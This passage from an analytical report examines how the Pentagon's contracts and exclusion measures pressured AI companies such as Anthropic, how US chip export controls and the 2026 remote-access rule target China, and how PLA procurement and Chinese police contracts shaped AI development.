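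The Pentagon then spread its business more widely. Blaze Media's *Why Big Tech's biggest just signed on* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Reflection among the Pentagon's suppliers. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it also means that a company that objects to a use may lose the work to a competitor. The company's limits are therefore a weaker check than the reluctance of the officers in Seoul, whom the president could not replace that night.

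### Why a small customer can set conditions

The Pentagon's direct contracts are tiny beside these companies' sales. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement was worth at most 0.7% of that:

$100 million ÷ $14 billion = 0.007

The same sum is at most 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue, which the company said was running above $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's rate had passed $65 billion, which would reduce the sum's share of its revenue to about 0.15%. None of these figures is an audited total, because companies usually calculate such rates by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve. The $200 million is also a maximum. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it announced OpenAI's agreement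 in June 2025.

Exclusion is a more powerful threat because it also affects a company's other customers. A defence contractor that builds products with Claude, or uses it to write their code, has to stop if it wants to keep its military work. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of its contract. Anthropic was trying to prove harm when it gave that estimate, but other evidence suggests that customers were worried. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

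Anthropic nevertheless refused and prospered. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, and they closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Refusing may also have helped it commercially. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in February that Amodei's position had won support from his staff and could help him recruit idealistic engineers. But Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so the case doesn't fully show how much exclusion can harm a company. A smaller company might not have survived that month or been able to pay for two lawsuits.

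The Pentagon's leverage over an AI company also depends on whether it can replace that company's products. In February, Claude was the only AI product approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a column in The New York Times, which is one reason the military kept using it in Iran after the talks collapsed. Once competitors had clearance, the Pentagon could remove Claude from most systems. It made an exception for Mythos, for which it had no comparable substitute.

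Few other governments could apply this kind of pressure. Poulson reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency has disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic for training and software licences. Anthropic would lose little by refusing changes requested by a customer of that size.

Even in the United States, the known changes are mostly to contracts, safeguards and special versions of models. There is little public evidence that defence money has changed how companies train the main models they sell to other customers. Vincent describes the replacements for Claude as "military-tuned" in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), which suggests that suppliers still start from a commercial model and adapt it.

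### How companies influence defence policy

Companies also shape what the government wants to buy. Eric Schmidt, whose commission urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI research, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, according to Poulson. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on new technology. They included the product chief of OpenAI and the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir, three companies that sell to the military or hope to.

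People move in the other direction too. Anthropic has hired James Baker, who used to run the Pentagon's internal think tank, and Teresa Carlson, who built up Amazon's cloud business with governments. People like them know how the department makes decisions and whom to call. A company can have good reasons to hire them, but a rival without them may find it harder to sell even a better product.

Investors have influenced safety rules as well. In May 2026 Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required companies to submit new models for a government safety review. The Times article says David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run the administration's AI policy, was among those who persuaded him. They argued that a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors. Mythos then alarmed officials enough that by August the administration was telling the largest developers it would review their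 new models after all.

The technology industry mostly sided with Anthropic in court. Trade associations, whose members also sell to the government and feared they could be treated the same way, filed briefs supporting the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google did so too, in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's business.

The least visible influence may come from company engineers who work inside agencies. An engineer who customises a model for the NSA knows better than most officials what it can do and what the next version might add. The agency therefore has a common principal-agent problem with the company, because the people advising officials on what to buy also profit from the sale.

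## How chip export controls and Chinese state procurement shape AI

The Pentagon influences AI companies mainly as a customer. Governments can also steer AI by keeping chips from a rival, as the United States has tried to do with China since 2022, or by directing their own industry, as China does through military doctrine and purchases by its police and army.

### Which chips and services the United States restricts

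Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China. The official aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities" in ways that threaten the United States and its allies.

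The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The main limit is a total processing performance score of 4,800. At first, the rules covered a chip above that limit only if it could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800, until the US Commerce Department dropped the data-speed requirement in October 2023. In December 2024 the department extended the controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*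 (2024).

The Trump administration then loosened the rules in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials judge each application to sell China the H200 or a weaker chip on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and more memory.

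Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, and how data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had said for years that its rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

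It reversed that position on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other main provisions:

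- Data centres that already sell this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, which means until mid-February 2027.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports.
- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the company files a notice.

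The rule also covers data centre customers that train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, its supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

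The threshold is fairly generous. Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 750 chips could supply in five months:

2,800,000 ÷ 750 ÷ 24 ≈ 156 days

A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power in one place to train a model like V3, though the leading models of 2026 need far more. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

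### What the Chinese military tries to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers, and researchers have collected thousands of them. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), describe requests from the past three years. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware, including these:

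| Date | What the PLA unit asked for | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not given |
| March 2025 | A training range for hackers, linked to DeepSeek and other models | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models |
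| August 2025 | A system built on a DeepSeek model | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images |

Other requests were for DeepSeek models to command groups of uncrewed vehicles and to produce propaganda. The army can thus benefit from American chips without owning any, by using models that Chinese companies trained on them.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, came to a similar conclusion in its annual report on 18 November. It said the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese processors still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Syria's state news agency, SANA, reports that the commission cited CSET's April study in support, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The commission adds that Chinese exercises this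 year practised using AI to recognise targets and divide them among weapons. It also says Chinese researchers complain that they have too little realistic data to train uncrewed systems, a shortage that has also hampered American forces.

Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, used more than 3,800 procurement records to trace a supplier network of 374 companies and institutions. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Because that period begins three years before the 2022 rules, the total doesn't measure attempts to evade them. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least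 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some buyers obscured their military links, and the chips were often hidden in large mixed orders.

The documents record requests rather than deliveries, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the documents require domestic technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that for security reasons the PLA could not rely on American chips. The documents contradict the strong form of that claim, because units kept requesting American chips, but he may still be right that they are a small part of what the PLA uses.

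The known orders are small. The 16 chips in the May 2025 request could run an existing model but not train one the size of V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 chips. Such orders are also far below the threshold in the remote-access rule. If American controls hold back the Chinese army, they probably do so mainly by slowing the companies whose models it uses.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. That fits the AI Security Institute's finding that China's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in cyber tests.

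A lag of months may seem too short for a country with far fewer advanced chips. But the power of the leading models grows so fast that even a large shortage of computing translates into a short delay. Suppose that a rival has 1/*k* of the leader's computing, and that better chips, bigger data centres and better methods together multiply what each side can do by *G* every year. The rival then reaches the leader's present level after:

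lag in years = log(*k*) ÷ log(*G*)

If *G* is 12, a rival with a fifth of the leader's computing is about 8 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 11 months behind, so halving the rival's computing adds only three months. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that both sides have equally good methods and grow equally fast. A rival can also shorten the lag by distillation, training its model on the outputs of a better one. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have done this with American models.

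Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which a comparison of the best models doesn't measure. An army that wants to analyse every drone video needs many chips, even if its model is as good as anyone's. But the small models that guide a drone to its target don't need the best chips.

### Slowing a rival or speeding its self-reliance

Supporters of the controls can cite the experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for the training. A US commission calls the gap in computing power "significant" and attributes it mainly to the controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks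 Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). It says China still struggles to make the best processors, memory and chipmaking machines, and has not matched CUDA, the software most AI programmers use with Nvidia's chips.

Opponents argue that the controls gave Huawei the customers it needed. Chinese AI companies had little reason to switch to inferior chips and rewrite their software while they could buy Nvidia's, and those that switch may not return. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He had an obvious interest in ending the controls, but other evidence supports his account. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour the controls, report that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese chips. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, reportedly trains language models on Huawei chips. Beijing has also told its AI laboratories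 to limit their use of foreign chips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping even the products it had licences for.

The Chinese government wanted self-reliance in chips long before the export controls of 2022. It set up a large national fund for chipmakers in 2014, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, led to targets for replacing foreign chips. The controls gave private companies a commercial reason to go along with this existing policy.

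So far, there is better evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers than that they help them. Any harm to the United States would come later, once Huawei has good chips and a large home market. Washington may also have weakened its own policy by alternately tightening and loosening the controls. Each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to stop buying from Nvidia, while each relaxation lets them buy chips the controls were meant to deny them.

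Large-scale smuggling also undermines the export controls, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which examines whether chips could report their own location. Singapore's Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

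### "Intelligentized" warfare and military-civil fusion

Chinese doctrine divides the modernisation of armed forces into stages. Mechanised forces rely on engines and armour, "informationized" forces on networks and sensors, and "intelligentized" forces on AI throughout their weapons, command and supply. The official English version of the government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also says that the PLA had not finished mechanising and risked falling a technological generation behind. In his report to the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

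These documents describe AI as a chance to catch up, so rivalry is an important motive here too. But "intelligentized warfare" is an ambition, and China has not fought a major war since 1979 in which to test it.

Military-civil fusion is the policy of making civilian and military research, production and infrastructure serve each other. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017. That year's national AI plan applied the policy to AI. In the English translation by researchers at the think tank New America, the plan calls for regular coordination among research institutes, universities, companies and military suppliers. It also calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for results to move both ways between laboratories and the army. Officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less since about 2020,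 by which time it had begun to alarm foreign governments, but they still call for "integrated" national strategies and capabilities.

China claims military-civil fusion as an advantage over the United States but still faces obstacles to it at home and abroad, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023). Much of the policy works through ordinary purchases, although Americans sometimes wrongly describe it as letting the army take whatever it likes from any company. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and a colleague examined AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers with at least two contracts were not traditional state-owned defence firms or research institutes, and many of them were young. PLA units have also asked for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek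 speech software, all of which have large civilian markets.

The Chinese state has to direct companies even less to get language models for its army. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models for anyone to download, so the Chinese army doesn't have to negotiate terms of use as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. It can download a model and hire a contractor to adapt it.

### What police contracts did for facial-recognition companies

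The best evidence that a state can change what AI companies produce comes from a study of Chinese police forces, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined a register of China's facial-recognition companies, nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and records of the software each company had registered with the authorities. They used a program to sort the software by its description into products for government and for commercial customers.

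A company that wins a police contract gets money, a reputation and, often, video of millions of faces to train its software on. To isolate the effect of the video, the economists compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras for their population and contracts with forces that had few. In a hypothetical example, companies working for the camera-rich forces go from 4 commercial products to 10, while those working for the camera-poor forces go from 4 to 7. The money or the reputation could explain the 3 products that both groups gain, but the 3 extra products in the camera-rich group are probably due to the video.

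The economists found that data-rich contracts led companies to release considerably more commercial software than data-poor contracts did, even though a large government order could easily have pulled engineers away from commercial work. This is probably because software trained on police video can also check faces at the door of an office or shop. The two groups of companies had similar trends before they won their contracts, which makes it less likely that police forces with many cameras had picked more promising companies.

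In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao asked why the police were buying surveillance technology. They matched the contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from an automated database of news reports. Local purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose in the quarter after an incident.

Places with more unrest might have bought more cameras anyway, for instance because they were growing quickly. To account for this, the economists used the weather, since rain keeps protesters at home but shouldn't otherwise affect whether the police order software three months later. Unrest that the weather helped to produce still led to purchases. Where the police had already bought more of the technology, fine weather later produced less unrest, which suggests that the purchases worked.

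The companies gained as well, releasing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before and becoming more likely to export. Young software companies often grow that fast without help, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the contracts caused it. The comparison between data-rich and data-poor contracts is stronger evidence.

### From the police to the army

These studies show that governments that fear their own people can fund advances in AI that spread to civilian products. They also fit Jon Lindsay's expectation that AI would suit surveillance, since frightened people can hide their opinions from censors more easily than they can avoid being recognized on camera.

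The effect is probably weaker for military purchases than for police purchases. Police forces and shopping centres both want to recognise faces, but few civilian customers need to recognise camouflaged tanks. Armies also keep their data secret, so a company that trains software on military radar recordings may not be able to use that software elsewhere. Finally, suppliers of targeting software may wait years for feedback from a war, whereas facial-recognition companies get feedback every day.

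The studies cover the 2010s, when facial recognition was one of the most advanced uses of AI in China and the government had more of the essential data than anyone else. Companies train today's language models largely on internet text, so the state has less to offer them. Police contracts are therefore good evidence that state demand can steer AI when the state holds something companies need. They can't show how much military contracts have changed DeepSeek's models, or whether Xi wants machines because he distrusts his officers, although the government could presumably use some of the software that identifies protesters to monitor officers too.

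### Private companies make most leading models

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026 says that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models released in 2025. The previous year's edition put the share at nearly 90% for 2024, up from 60% for 2023. Which models count as notable is partly a matter of judgment, and a secret military model wouldn't appear in the count. But such models would need large numbers of chips and scarce engineers, and there is no public sign that any government has built one that matches the best commercial models.

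In China, too, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop the most capable models, to McFaul and Bresnick's knowledge. These companies are less independent of the state than American ones, because the party can pressure them in many ways and a court is unlikely to stop it. In its guidance on foreign chips, Beijing asks the laboratories to use hardware on which DeepSeek had already failed to train a new model. If the government insists, its army may have to wait longer for a better model.
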